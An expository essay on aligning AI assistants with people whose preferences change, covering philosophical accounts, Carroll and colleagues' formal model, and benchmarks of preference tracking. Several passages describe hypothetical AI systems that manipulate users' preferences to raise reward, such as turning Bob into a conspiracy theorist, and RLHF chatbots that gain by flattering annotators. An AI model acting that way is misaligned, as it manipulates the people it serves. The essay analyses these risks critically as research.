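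Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that developers repeat a small share of the questions to look for these problems. For the three answers at the start, each annotator could compare all three pairs twice. If every annotator's choices were stable and fitted a ranking, the cycle would come from disagreement between annotators. If one annotator's choices were stable but circular, she would have a cyclic preference. If her choices changed from one time to the next, she might have no firm preference.

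One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean comforting. Repeating the question won't reveal this difference, because each can give the same answers every time and still disagree with the other about which reply is more helpful. A reward model trained on both would average their judgments as if they had answered the same question. Somebody would have to ask the annotators what they thought the question meant to discover the difference.

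## Which preferences should an agent serve when a person's preferences change?

Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore those instructions and order fast food. Carroll, Foote and colleagues use this case in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) to ask whether the assistant should follow her earlier request or her later one. Even a perfect reward model wouldn't settle this, because it would correctly show that her preferences had changed.

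Some versions of the case are easy. If Alice is just hungry after a long day, this is the kind of lapse she asked the assistant to guard against. If her doctor has told her that the problem has cleared up, the reason for her instruction is gone, and the assistant can stop following it. The case is harder if her health is the same and she knows all the facts, but over the months she has come to care more about enjoying her meals and less about living longer, because neither her earlier preference nor her present one is a mistake.

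The case is even harder if the assistant caused the change. Carroll and colleagues suppose that developers trained the assistant to maximize Alice's future satisfaction, and that it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfied her more than constantly encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly without guilt and is truly satisfied, though she would have been horrified by this outcome when she gave the first instruction.

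### Earlier and later selves

Derek Parfit described a similar conflict in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young Russian socialist expects to inherit a large estate and signs a document giving the land to the peasants. He can revoke it only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise never to give it, even if he asks. In middle age he does ask. Parfit suggests that she may think she made her promise to the young man, and that the older man can't release her from it.

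Parfit thought that what matters over a lifetime is how strongly a person's earlier and later selves are connected, for example by memories and intentions. Alice next week is closely connected to Alice today, while Alice in thirty years may be more like a relative. If the connection is weak, the old instruction looks like one person restricting another, but the later Alice is also less entitled to cancel it on the earlier Alice's behalf, so the weak connection doesn't settle whom the assistant should obey.

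The simplest rule is to act on present preferences. Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change* (2023), attribute this view to the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs and raise a doubt about it. In their example, Luke loves his work but expects that he will one day prefer to retire and go fishing. If only his present preferences count, he might save less money now so that he can't afford to retire later. The rule also creates a problem for an assistant, because each of Alice's instructions expressed her preferences when she gave it. If the assistant always follows the latest instruction, Alice can never bind herself, which is what she wanted its help with.

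Edna Ullmann-Margalit suggested in 2006 that people facing such choices should consult their meta-preferences. A drug addict may want the drug and also prefer not to want it. Likewise, if Alice orders fast food but wishes she still cared about her health, the assistant has some reason to refuse. But meta-preferences change too, and once Alice has stopped worrying about her health, she may be glad she did. Strohmaier and Messerli also doubt that meta-preferences always deserve priority. A woman might want to become someone who prefers family life to travel, succeed, and be less happy as a result.

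In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew treats a person's past, present and future selves as a group and combines their utilities. Each self gets a weight, the weights add up to 1, and the person chooses the option with the highest weighted average utility. Strohmaier and Messerli illustrate this with Anne, who once dreamed of starting a family and now wants to keep travelling. If she has a child, she will probably be glad she settled down.

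| Anne's self | Utility of settling down | Utility of travelling |
|---|---|---|
| Past | 2 | 1 |
| Present | 1 | 2 |
| Future | 2 | 1 |

Suppose the weights are 0.1 for the past, 0.6 for the present and 0.3 for the future. Settling down then scores 0.1 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.4, and travelling scores 1.6, so she should travel. If we lower the present self's weight to 0.4 and share the rest between the other two, the scores swap and she should settle down. With these utilities, the answer depends only on whether her present self gets more or less than half the weight.

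She also doesn't know which future self she will become. Strohmaier and Messerli split the future weight between the self in the table and a second possible self who rates settling down at 5. With the original weights, settling down then scores 1.85 and beats travelling, so the strong preference of one possible self is enough to reverse the decision.

This calculation makes sense only if a 5 from one self means the same as a 5 from another. The theorems behind utility functions don't guarantee this for one person's selves, just as they don't for different people. Pettigrew replies that people understand their own past selves much better than they understand other people. Strohmaier and Messerli point out that memory is a poor guide even to one's own past selves, because people often misremember how much they valued an experience.

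Pettigrew doesn't think rationality alone fixes the weights, but he offers reasons for choosing some over others. Past selves deserve some weight for sacrifices that benefit the present self. A future self should count for more if it shares more of Anne's memories and beliefs, or if its values are closer to hers. Giving more weight to similar values suits a student who despises money and would feel like a sell-out if he studied business to please a richer, greedier version of himself. It is less attractive for an addict, whose recovered self might have very different values and so would count for little.

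An assistant that used Pettigrew's formula could raise the average by steering Anne towards becoming whichever future self gives the highest scores. Anne doesn't have this problem when she thinks about her own life. The formula would need some restriction so that making Anne easier to please doesn't count as an improvement.

### When the agent can change the goal

To study this problem formally, Carroll and colleagues start from the standard model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of situations, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one situation to another, and a single reward function that scores every step. Their version, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, adds the person's cognitive state, written θ. This covers anything that affects how she evaluates what happens, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions.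 Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the agent's actions can change the cognitive state as well as the situation:

situation and θ now, plus the agent's action → situation and θ at the next step

The same step can therefore get different scores from different reward functions, so the instruction "maximize the reward" is incomplete until someone specifies which θ to use. Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous if no way of acting is best under every reward function the person could come to have.

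Their main example is Bob, who initially doesn't believe in conspiracy theories. At each step, an AI system can show him some, which makes him a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one. It can also do nothing, in which case he doesn't believe in them at the next step, even if he did before.

| Who is scoring | The AI shows Bob conspiracy theories | The AI does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is now | −100 | 10 |
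| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

Suppose the system maximizes Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at each step. The first time it shows him conspiracy theories, he hates them (−100). After that, he is a conspiracy theorist and enjoys them every time he sees them (100 each).

| Number of steps | Total if the AI always influences Bob | Total if it leaves him alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
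| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

So a system that plans three or more steps ahead will turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, even though he objects at the start. This will happen even if the system has no hostile intentions and is right about what he likes.

Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for people who have two possible sets of preferences and can't go back once they have changed. Suppose the AI can get a higher long-run average score per step after changing the person than it ever could without changing her. Then changing her is always the best policy if the AI plans far enough ahead. If changing her greatly lowers the score at first, the change only takes longer to raise the total.

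Somebody who believes that only felt satisfaction matters could accept this conclusion because, if the numbers are right, Bob will be better off as a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues reply that this requires adding up scores over time and comparing them between different selves, and philosophers dispute both. The scores would also be easy to manipulate, because each self could always override the other by giving more extreme ratings. Over ten steps, Bob could prevent the change by rating the first exposure −1,000 instead of −100, which would bring the total for influencing him down to −100. But if his conspiracy-theorist self then rated each later exposure 300 instead of 100, the total would rise to 1,700.

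### Why the first preferences are no safer

One precaution is to score everything by the preferences Bob had at the start. Conspiracy theories then score −100 every time, so the system leaves him alone. The system should also have no incentive to change his mind, since his later opinions don't affect the score.

But the result depends on when Bob starts using the system. If he is already a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep showing him conspiracy theories because he wanted them at the start. If he later loses interest and asks it to stop, the policy that best satisfies his initial preferences is to win him back. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob again every few months what he wants might not solve this, because after months of conspiracy theories he may repeat his first answer.

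They describe a similar danger with a therapy chatbot. Its developers first learn what Charlie wants from therapy, then train the chatbot to satisfy those wants over many conversations. If Charlie starts out endorsing unhealthy ways of thinking, the chatbot will tend to encourage them, even if he would have come to question them on his own.

A person's preferences may still change when an agent serves the initial ones. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, whether or not it makes him happy, but he won't pursue it unless his assistant motivates him. By his initial preferences, the assistant should therefore push him into poetry. Once he is a poet he hates it, scoring it −10 at every step, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because the young Derek would have approved. Derek's preferences changed because he lived the life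 he had wanted, not because the assistant set out to change them. Carroll and colleagues show that the recommendation stays the same however unhappy the later Derek is.

### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of who should do the scoring. They devised the fifth and eighth, and the others resemble existing methods or proposals.

| Objective | Preferences that score each step | How it can fail |
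|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at that step | Turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist if the system plans at least three steps ahead |
| Final reward | Those she has at the end, looking back | Rewards winning her over by any means; Bob's system influences him even if it plans only one step ahead |
| Initial reward | Those she had at the start | Locks them in, and can make her later self miserable, as with Derek |
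| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had at that step without the system | Can't help her improve on that course, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those she has at that step, but the system may not alter how her preferences develop | Often leaves the system nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | Those she has now, with no thought for later steps | Makes the system less capable, and can still reward harmful influence that pays off at once |
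| Privileged reward | One set that somebody has declared correct, such as those she would have if fully informed | Somebody has to choose the set, and pursuing it can push her away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every set she could come to have, all of which must rate the system at least as highly as doing nothing | Often only doing nothing passes |

Myopic reward removes the system's incentive to convert Bob, because the benefits come later, but it can encourage other kinds of influence. In another example, a misleading headline earns a click now but makes the reader trust the site less afterwards. A system that looks one step ahead keeps choosing clickbait, while one that looks further ahead stops because the lost trust reduces its later reward. A longer horizon therefore discourages influence that lowers later reward but encourages influence that raises it, and a designer has to choose one horizon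 for both.

ParetoUD (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability") is the most cautious objective. A policy must be at least as good as inaction under all the person's possible reward functions. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that can't be made better under one reward function without becoming worse under another. For Bob, any exposure to conspiracy theories is worse than inaction under his original preferences, so the system does nothing. If Alice's two selves disagreed about both ordering the fast food and refusing to order it, the same test would stop her assistant from doing either, unless one of them counted as inaction. Deciding what counts as inaction is a serious difficulty in practice. A refusal looks like inaction, but Alice may have deleted her other food apps because she relies on the assistant. A news feed has to show its readers something, and it isn't obvious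 which order of articles would count as doing nothing.

Existing training methods don't fit these categories exactly. Carroll and colleagues argue that a recommender system trained by reinforcement learning to maximize clicks over time comes closest to real-time reward, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. RLHF for chatbots can resemble two objectives, depending on what counts as a step. If each word is a step, it resembles final reward, because annotators judge the whole answer after reading it. The chatbot can then gain by flattering or persuading them along the way. If each reply is a step, standard RLHF is myopic, because it optimizes only one reply ahead. In practice, the training data mix the judgments of many people in many states of mind, which amounts to a privileged reward that nobody deliberately chose.

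Carroll and colleagues doubt that any formula of this kind could work in every case, and they give a second example with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she hates (−100), or leave her alone (10). Once she is exercising, she feels energetic, wants the nudges (100) and would hate being left alone (−100). Many people would want the AI to leave Bob alone but might approve of nudging Diana. An objective that depends only on the scores and on how actions change them must treat both cases alike, so it will get one wrong.

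The model seems to leave something out, and a richer description would probably distinguish exercise from conspiracy theories. But somebody would still have to decide which additional facts matter, and scores learned from Bob and Diana wouldn't contain those facts.

### Have AI systems changed what people want?

Carroll and colleagues invented the scores for Bob, Derek and Diana. Their examples show what certain objectives would reward, not how often real systems change people. For evidence, Kanwal and Tran point to several studies of online platforms:

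- In an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users, changing which posts appeared in people's feeds shifted the emotions they expressed.
- In a randomized study before the 2018 US elections, people who gave up Facebook consumed less news, became less politically polarized and reported greater well-being.
- Recommender systems made people's consumption more alike over time, without making them more satisfied overall.
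- Generative AI tools improved individuals' creative work but made the work of different people less varied.

These results are good evidence that platforms and AI tools affect how people feel and behave, but weaker evidence that they change what people want. Someone can write gloomier posts for a week without wanting anything different. With nearly 700,000 participants, an experiment can also detect effects too small to matter to any one of them. The study of people who gave up Facebook measures the effect of the whole platform, so it can't separate the effect of the ranking algorithm from that of friends, adverts or time spent on a phone.

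The finding about recommender systems comes closest to the worry about Alice, but a change in tastes may not be the cause. If a delivery app lists the same three restaurants first for everyone, people will order more alike even if their tastes stay the same. To find out whether tastes had changed, researchers would have to offer everyone the same full menu away from the app and check whether their choices were still more alike than before.

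Kanwal and Tran offer less evidence about chatbots. They say that users can come to depend emotionally on AI therapists and romantic partners, citing a 2025 newspaper feature about people who marry their chatbots and a 2025 review of ethical problems with AI in mental health care. Such cases show that people can form strong attachments to chatbots, but people who were already lonely may be more likely to seek one out, so the cases don't show how much the chatbot changed them.

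A convincing experiment would randomly assign people to different assistants, or to none, and measure their preferences before and after by some means other than the assistant. The group without an assistant is essential because people's preferences also change on their own within weeks. Researchers would then need to measure preferences again some time after people stopped using the assistant, to see whether any effect lasted.

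### Governing how preferences change

Kanwal and Tran consider it unrealistic to prevent AI systems from influencing people. In their approach, Constructive Alignment, designers should instead decide what kinds of influence are acceptable and build those limits into the system. Like Carroll and colleagues, Kanwal and Tran model a person's preferences as changing alongside her beliefs and circumstances. They also separate what the AI does from how designers set up the interaction. For example, Alice's assistant may choose which dishes to suggest, while its designers decide whether it shows calorie counts.

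The system tries to improve the person's estimated well-being over the whole period, but only in ways that satisfy five requirements. Kanwal and Tran call these requirements meta-preferences, although designers, not users, would set them.

- Inner coherence: the system should not create lasting conflict between a person's immediate wants, practical goals, sense of identity and deeper values.
- Reflective endorsement: at the end of the period, she should not wish that things had gone differently in some way that was readily available.
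- Bounded influence: her preferences should not move too far from where they would have been under a baseline, such as minimal intervention or a human tutor.
- Epistemic integrity: the system should not make her factual beliefs less accurate where her preferences depend on them.
- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less certain the system is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

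This improves on a single objective because one requirement can rule out a case that another allows. Reflective endorsement alone has the same flaw as final reward, since Bob the conspiracy theorist would endorse his conversion. But if the theories are false, converting him violates epistemic integrity, while nudging Diana to exercise need not give her any false beliefs. The approach can therefore distinguish the two cases even though their scores are identical.

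Alice's case is a harder test because her desire for fast food conflicts with her desire to be healthy. An assistant could restore inner coherence by helping her stick to her diet, or equally well by talking her out of caring about her health, as the satisfaction-maximizing assistant did. Kanwal and Tran would prefer to revise a lower-level goal so that it supports a deeper commitment, but the measures of disagreement they suggest don't distinguish between these two ways of restoring coherence. Epistemic integrity would rule out telling her that fast food is harmless, but the assistant could still praise her choices and change the subject whenever she mentioned her doctor.

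That leaves bounded influence to do much of the work, and the formula for it needs repair. It measures influence at each step as

distance between (expected preferences with the system) and (expected preferences under the baseline)

Suppose Alice rates her interest in healthy food at 5 out of 10 and would still do so under the baseline. The assistant is equally likely to move her rating to 2 or 8, depending on how an early conversation goes. Her expected rating is still 5, so the assistant's measured influence is zero, even though her rating is certain to change by three points. Comparing the full range of outcomes instead of their averages would fix this.

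There are two limits, one on the total over the whole period and one on the distance at each step. Kanwal and Tran intend the second to limit how fast preferences change, but it limits how far they can be from the baseline at any time. With a limit of two points, the assistant may move Alice by two points overnight but not by three points over ten years. A limit on speed would have to compare the distance at each step with that at the step before.

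### Who decides which changes are legitimate?

Even with better formulas, somebody would still have to choose how much influence to allow and what baseline to measure it against. Two points of influence may be too much for a shopping app and too little for a language teacher. The baseline matters even more. If the baseline is what would happen without the system, helping an addict recover counts as influence but leaving him addicted doesn't. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that this baseline is inadequate when existing preferences reflect addiction, discrimination or violence. They also accept that alignment remains underdetermined until someone says which changes count as improvements.

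Kanwal and Tran present this as a reason to make such judgments openly. Societies already do this when schools try to teach fairness and health campaigns try to make people want to quit smoking. Users and regulators can examine and dispute a written limit on influence. By contrast, a recommender trained to maximize clicks favours some changes in people's preferences over others, though nobody has defended that choice. Kanwal and Tran also think the requirements should be stricter for systems that last longer, know more about their users or influence them more.

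This is a fair defence of the approach, but it doesn't answer the objection. Constructive Alignment lists what designers have to decide, but a designer with bad judgment could satisfy all five requirements by setting generous limits and a convenient baseline. Designers can't avoid the choice either, because an assistant that does nothing leaves people's preferences to be shaped by other influences, including adverts and other apps.

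People manage to help friends and relatives who change without having a theory of how to do it, which makes Carroll and colleagues cautiously optimistic that AI systems can also learn to make acceptable trade-offs. Friends often know how a change came about and can take that into account. They would probably respect Alice's change of mind if she had thought about how she wanted to spend her remaining years, but probably not if her assistant had worn her down. The assistant could keep a record of its own part in the change, though someone else would have to check it.

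An assistant can also postpone the decision about dinner in a way that it can't with parenthood. When Alice asks for fast food, the assistant could remind her of her instruction, order something else that evening and ask her again the next morning. If she no longer wants to drop the diet, it was right to wait. If she still does, the request wasn't a passing craving, but the assistant still has to choose between her earlier instruction and her current wish to cancel it.

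## How well do current AI assistants track a person's changing preferences?

An assistant can't weigh Alice's old preferences against her new ones unless it notices the change, and people often don't announce when their preferences change. A diner may tell her assistant that she has had a baby without adding that she now wants dinners she can eat with one hand. HorizonBench, the test for which Li and colleagues collected their 13 weeks of ratings, checks whether AI models notice such changes.

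The benchmark's 360 users are simulated. A program keeps a record of each user's preferences, and a language model writes conversations to fit them, spanning six months and about 4,300 messages per user. Occasionally a life event changes several preferences at once. The user mentions the event without stating the new preferences, though later conversations may reveal them. The model being tested reads the history and picks which of five replies suits the user best. If the user's preference has changed, one of the wrong replies usually suits the old preference. The conversations are based on the program's record, so every question has an intended answer, which real chat logs would not provide.

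One simulated user, Mei Ling Chen, runs a restaurant in Philadelphia. In September she is getting over a breakup and asks the assistant for more of its comforting stories. In October there is a fire at the restaurant, and in November she wins a heritage award. By then the program has changed the support she prefers from stories to step-by-step plans. On 4 December, nervous about a radio debate the next day, she asks for a "confidence jolt". The model can choose:

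- a story about a lone advocate walking to City Hall, which suits her old preference
- a three-step plan for the debate, which is the intended answer
- some questions to reflect on
- a quick list of tips
- sympathy and a moment to breathe

All five would be reasonable replies to a stranger, so the model has to use what it knows about her. But the plan and the list of tips are quite similar, and someone who asks for a jolt might well prefer the tips.

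### What the scores show

The best of 25 models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, chose the intended reply 52.8% of the time. The average was 26.3%, and ten models scored below the 20% that guessing would produce.

These scores understate what the models can do. Li and colleagues kept a question only if five models all got it wrong without the full history. This removed questions that a model could answer without knowing the user, but it also favoured questions where the most plausible answer is wrong. A model that tends to choose the same answers as those five will do worse than chance unless the history changes its answers. When only three of the five models had to get a question wrong for it to be kept, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 73.7%. The filter may also explain some odd rankings, such as the small, older Claude 3.5 Haiku scoring 32.5% and GPT-5 only 13.5%.

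All 25 models were less accurate when a preference had changed than when it hadn't, by 2.7 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 4.2). The gap was similar whichever of three language models wrote the conversations, so it isn't specific to one of them. But the gap is small, and the models averaged only 27.9% even on preferences that had never changed, so most of the difficulty has some other cause.

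When models answered wrongly, they chose the outdated reply 29.2% of the time on average, and every model exceeded the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly over the four wrong replies. However, the average was 38.2% for conversations written by OpenAI's o3 and 25.7% and 24.6% for those by the other two writers, so nearly all of the excess comes from one set. The 25% baseline may also be too low. The outdated reply matches a preference from the user's record, while a language model made up the other wrong replies to contrast with the right answer, so models might choose the outdated reply more often even without seeing the user's history. A better baseline would be how often models choose it without the history.

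### Telling the model about the change

Li and colleagues tested two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, on 200 questions. They varied what each model could read before answering.

| What the model read | Astra: right answer | Astra: outdated answer | Argon: right answer | Argon: outdated answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 29.5% | 63.5% | 19.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 38.0% | 58.0% | 23.5% |
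| The same, plus a sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 24.5% | 69.0% | 17.0% |

Cutting the history to the relevant conversations made it about twenty times shorter, but neither model did better, so length was not the main obstacle. Adding one sentence in which the user states her new preference raised Astra's accuracy by 22 points and Argon's by 11. As a check, the researchers replaced that sentence with an irrelevant one about clearing out an inbox. This made almost no difference to Astra but raised Argon's score by 4.6 points, so the evidence that Argon had missed the change is weaker.

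Li and colleagues conclude that remembering what a user said and knowing what she wants now are separate abilities. Astra's improvement supports this, but it still chose the wrong reply 51% of the time even when the user had stated her new preference outright. About half of those wrong replies suited her old preference, roughly the same share as before Astra was told the new one. Failing to infer the change can't explain these errors, because the user had stated it. Several conversations illustrating the old preference may have outweighed a single sentence about the new one. Unclear replies may also have contributed, since both models could identify which preference a reply was meant to suit only about 82% of the time.

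### Is the intended answer the right one?

After a fire, one restaurant owner might want plans and another might want comfort, so an assistant that infers a person's new preferences from a life event may be relying on a stereotype.

To test whether the intended answers were reasonable, Li and colleagues showed three annotators each user's profile, earlier preference and comments about the event, and asked which of five preferences the user would have afterwards. The majority's choice matched the intended answer on 86.7% of 60 items. The annotators had an easier task than the models, because they knew which preference was in question and could rule out the old one. Their agreement shows that people share expectations about how such events affect someone, but not that the events really have those effects. The language model that invented the changes probably drew on the same expectations.

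In the researchers' own survey of real people, most events were not followed by large changes in preferences. A cautious assistant would therefore often assume after an event that the old preference still holds, or ask the user. HorizonBench penalizes that assumption whenever the preference has changed, and the model can't ask the user questions before it answers.

But this objection doesn't apply to all the errors. In 91 of the 200 questions, the user had shown her new preference in a later conversation, so the model didn't have to guess from the event alone. Even when given only the relevant conversations, Astra got 35.2% of these right, and Argon 65.9%. When the event was the only clue, they scored 20.2% and 51.4%.

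### Searching the history and taking notes

Rereading months of conversation before every reply takes a lot of computation, so many assistants search for relevant messages or keep notes instead. On HorizonBench, when Claude Opus 4.5 saw only ten messages found by searching the history, its accuracy on changed preferences fell from 52.1% to between 40% and 43%, depending on how the messages were selected.

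The search methods look for messages that resemble the question, but a message about a fire doesn't resemble a request for encouragement before a debate. Keyword search found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of questions, less than the 22.1% that picking messages at random would have achieved. Astra and Argon also scored lower when they answered from notes than when they read the conversations themselves. They had written these notes from the relevant conversations, with instructions to record any preference that had changed and why. Using the notes, Astra scored 21.5% and Argon scored 42.0%.

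Searching past messages can work better when they contain a direct clue to the person's preference. *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents RealPref, a test with 100 simulated users and 1,300 preferences that later events don't replace. Earlier messages in the test state or hint at the preferences themselves. With very long histories, giving GPT-5 the five past messages most similar to the question helped more than reminding it to consider the user's preferences or showing it worked examples.

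RealPref also has models write their own replies, which another AI model scores from 1 to 5. Scores fell as histories grew longer and when users hinted at their preferences instead of stating them. Guo and colleagues prefer written replies to multiple-choice questions, partly because a model can sometimes identify the right option just by how different it looks from the others. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini wrote much more suitable replies than Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, although both scored below it on HorizonBench. The tests measure different skills, but the reversal is another reason not to treat a HorizonBench score as a general measure of how well a model serves its users.

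### When a memory goes out of date

Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, test whether a model can recognize that an old memory no longer holds. In one example, a user who cycles to work every day mentions months later that she has broken her leg. The test covers 400 such scenarios and asks three kinds of question about each:

- Does she still cycle to work?
- Since she rides every day, can you write a maintenance plan for her bike?
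- Can you suggest a commute for this week?

The second question assumes something that is no longer true, and the third requires the model to use the new information without being prompted to. The best model got 55.2% of all the questions right. Models often retrieved the new information but failed to act on it. HorizonBench can't show this distinction as directly because it uses a single choice of reply.

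However, a broken leg changes what the user can do now, not necessarily what she likes. This is context dependence, and an assistant that deleted her love of cycling would have to learn it again in the spring. Some of the intended inferences are also uncertain. In another example, a user used to life in Portland mentions finding a bark scorpion in her boot during relentless dry heat. Chao and colleagues treat this as showing that she no longer lives in Portland, but she could be on holiday.

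*EvoArena* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes a test, PersonaMem-Evo, in which each user's preferences change more than once. Many memory systems keep only the latest version of a preference, so they can't answer questions about what a user used to want or why she changed her mind. Xu and colleagues' system, EvoMem, also saves the old entry, the reason for the change and the evidence for it. It raised accuracy by only 1.5% on average across EvoArena, which also covers two kinds of software task, but it helped more with questions about how preferences had developed.

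A record of old preferences is useful even when the assistant should no longer follow them. *HabitusMem* (2026) describes a memory system that keeps a withdrawn preference and marks it as withdrawn. In one case study, this allowed the assistant to recognize that three answer options relied on the withdrawn preference, even though they worded it differently. If the system had deleted the preference, it would have had nothing to compare the options with.

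### Keeping several guesses open

An assistant can keep several descriptions of what a person wants and adjust its confidence in each. In *HyperTrace* (Shen, Mao and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes five descriptions of what the user might want, each with a weight. Whenever the user chooses between replies, the model estimates how appealing each reply would be if a given description were true. The Bradley–Terry formula, extended to cover more than two replies, turns these estimates into the probability of the user's choice under each description. The system multiplies each description's weight by its probability and rescales the weights to add up to 1.

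Suppose the assistant has just two descriptions of Mei Ling, with 80% of the weight on "wants stories" and 20% on "wants plans". Each description scores the reply it favours one point higher, which gives that reply a 73% chance of being chosen. If she picks a plan, the weights become 0.8 × 0.27 = 0.216 for stories and 0.2 × 0.73 = 0.146 for plans, or about 60% and 40% after rescaling. If she picks a second plan, "wants plans" takes the lead at 65%. The leading description therefore changes after a few choices in the same direction, not after a single unusual one. After a long run of stories, the weights would adapt slowly, so HyperTrace also revises or replaces the descriptions as it goes.

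Shen and colleagues tested the method on recorded choices by 50 real people in PRISM, the dataset of chatbot ratings. After 20 exchanges, it predicted which reply a person had chosen 61.4% of the time, compared with 54.4% for the best competing method. It skipped about half of the exchanges, such as greetings, because they revealed little about the person's preferences. Without this filter, accuracy fell to 50.5%.

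These results show that the method learns about people, but not that it detects changes in what they want. Its predictions could improve because it is gradually learning a preference that never changes. The method also requires people to choose between alternative replies, which most users rarely do in everyday conversations.

### How much do we know about real users?

Other tests use data from real people, though none of those below follows individuals through known changes in their preferences. *AlpsBench* (2026) uses real conversations between people and language models, and reports that models struggle with drifting preferences. But real conversations don't show exactly when a preference changed, or whether it changed at all.

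*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) starts from more than a million records of what people liked, watched or skipped on social media. To protect privacy, the underlying dataset pools the records of about ten people with similar interests and draws 200 artificial users from such pools. When an artificial user appears to switch interests, the records may therefore come from two people whose interests never changed. This is the same problem as pooling annotators with different rankings, and it makes the dataset better suited to studying what people like than how an individual changes.

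Better memory doesn't guarantee better replies. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) compared replies written with and without access to memories of the user. When the instructions encouraged heavy personalization, users preferred the reply written without memories in 49.3% of comparisons. An assistant may remember a preference correctly and still annoy someone by bringing it up when it isn't relevant.

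Researchers could use the survey behind HorizonBench for a more direct test by giving a model one participant's earlier ratings and description of a planned event, then asking it to predict that participant's later ratings. If the predictions were no more accurate than assuming the ratings stayed the same, there would be little reason for an assistant to infer new tastes from an event alone.

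## What can an agent aim at if there is no single utility function to learn?

An assistant could try to correct a person's inconsistent preferences. Suppose a diner prefers pineapple pizza to mushroom, onion to pineapple, and mushroom to onion. The assistant could treat one of these preferences as a mistake, drop it, and follow the ranking that remains. The money-pump argument is the usual reason for thinking this would help her.

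### Paying to go round in a circle

The diner has a mushroom pizza and values each improvement at more than ten cents. A waiter offers to replace it with a pineapple pizza for ten cents, and she accepts. She then pays ten cents to swap pineapple for onion, and another ten cents to swap onion for mushroom. She has her original pizza again but is 30 cents poorer, and the waiter can repeat the cycle, which would cost her $30 over a hundred rounds.

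If she knows which three offers are coming, she can avoid this by reasoning backwards from the last one. She would accept the last swap, so accepting the second would leave her with the mushroom pizza and 30 cents less. She would rather stop at pineapple, so she pays 10 cents for a pizza she likes better and refuses the other two swaps.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, set out to catch people who look ahead like this. In a version from Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, the waiter announces three offers, and accepting any of them ends the bargaining:

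1. Pay ten cents and keep the mushroom pizza.
2. Swap it for onion, free.
3. Swap it for pineapple, free.

If she reached the third offer, she would take the pineapple. The second offer is therefore really a choice between onion and pineapple, and she would take the onion. That makes the first offer a choice between paying ten cents for mushroom and ending up with onion, so she pays. She could have kept the same pizza for nothing by refusing all three offers.

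So a cycle can cost even a careful person money, but that doesn't show which of her three preferences is the mistake. Waiters like this one are rare, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite an argument that competition drives such traders out of the market. The assistant could also protect her without changing what she wants, by refusing to pay for a pizza she already has.

*A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) argues for repair on different grounds. People often choose in cycles even though they agree that preferences should be transitive, so an AI system that copies their choices also copies their oversights. The paper proposes applying transitivity after every answer. Once the diner says she prefers onion to pineapple and pineapple to mushroom, the system infers that she prefers onion to mushroom without asking.

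That saves questions, but in her case the inference is wrong, and the result depends on which question the assistant skips. If it never asks her to compare onion and mushroom, it concludes that onion is her favourite. If it skips pineapple and mushroom, it concludes mushroom, and if it skips onion and pineapple, it concludes pineapple. The assistant would do better to show her the cycle and let her decide which preference to give up. The student who told Tversky that his own rule couldn't make his choices intransitive might well have changed his mind on seeing the results. But if someone stands by all three preferences, protecting them from the waiter matters more than giving them a new ranking.

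### Avoiding the pump without a full ranking

The pizza argument covers only cycles. Mongin (2012) points out in *The Extended Money Pump Argument* that it doesn't rule out other failures of transitivity, such as the coffee drinker who can't taste one more grain of sugar. The argument also doesn't show that preferences must be complete. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) lists several economists, including Robert Aumann and Truman Bewley, who deny that rationality requires people to be able to compare everything. It also cites an argument that incomplete preferences are compatible with preference reversals. If so, someone who chooses one bet but prices the other higher may be unable to rank them, and correcting the reversal would give her a preference she never had.

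Gaps in preferences can still seem to leave people worse off. The forum post *Why Not Subagents?* gives the example of someone who prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of them. She might swap pepperoni for anchovy and later anchovy for mushroom, since she doesn't mind either swap, and end up with mushroom when she could have kept pepperoni.

*There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) proposes that an agent never take an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. If she has given up pepperoni for anchovy, she refuses to swap the anchovy for mushroom, because she likes mushroom less than pepperoni. Thornley argues that if the agent's strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the offers, this rule never makes her act against a preference and protects her from every money pump that exploits gaps in her preferences.

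Gustafsson would reject the rule because he thinks a choice should depend only on the options that are still open, and the pepperoni no longer is. He constructs a longer series of offers in which a person who chooses this way, and who has gaps in her preferences, pays a small fee at the start to avoid the risk of paying a larger one later. Thornley's rule would prevent this too, so the dispute is over whether she may let past offers guide her. It's hard to see why she shouldn't, since she has no preference between the remaining options and has to pick one somehow.

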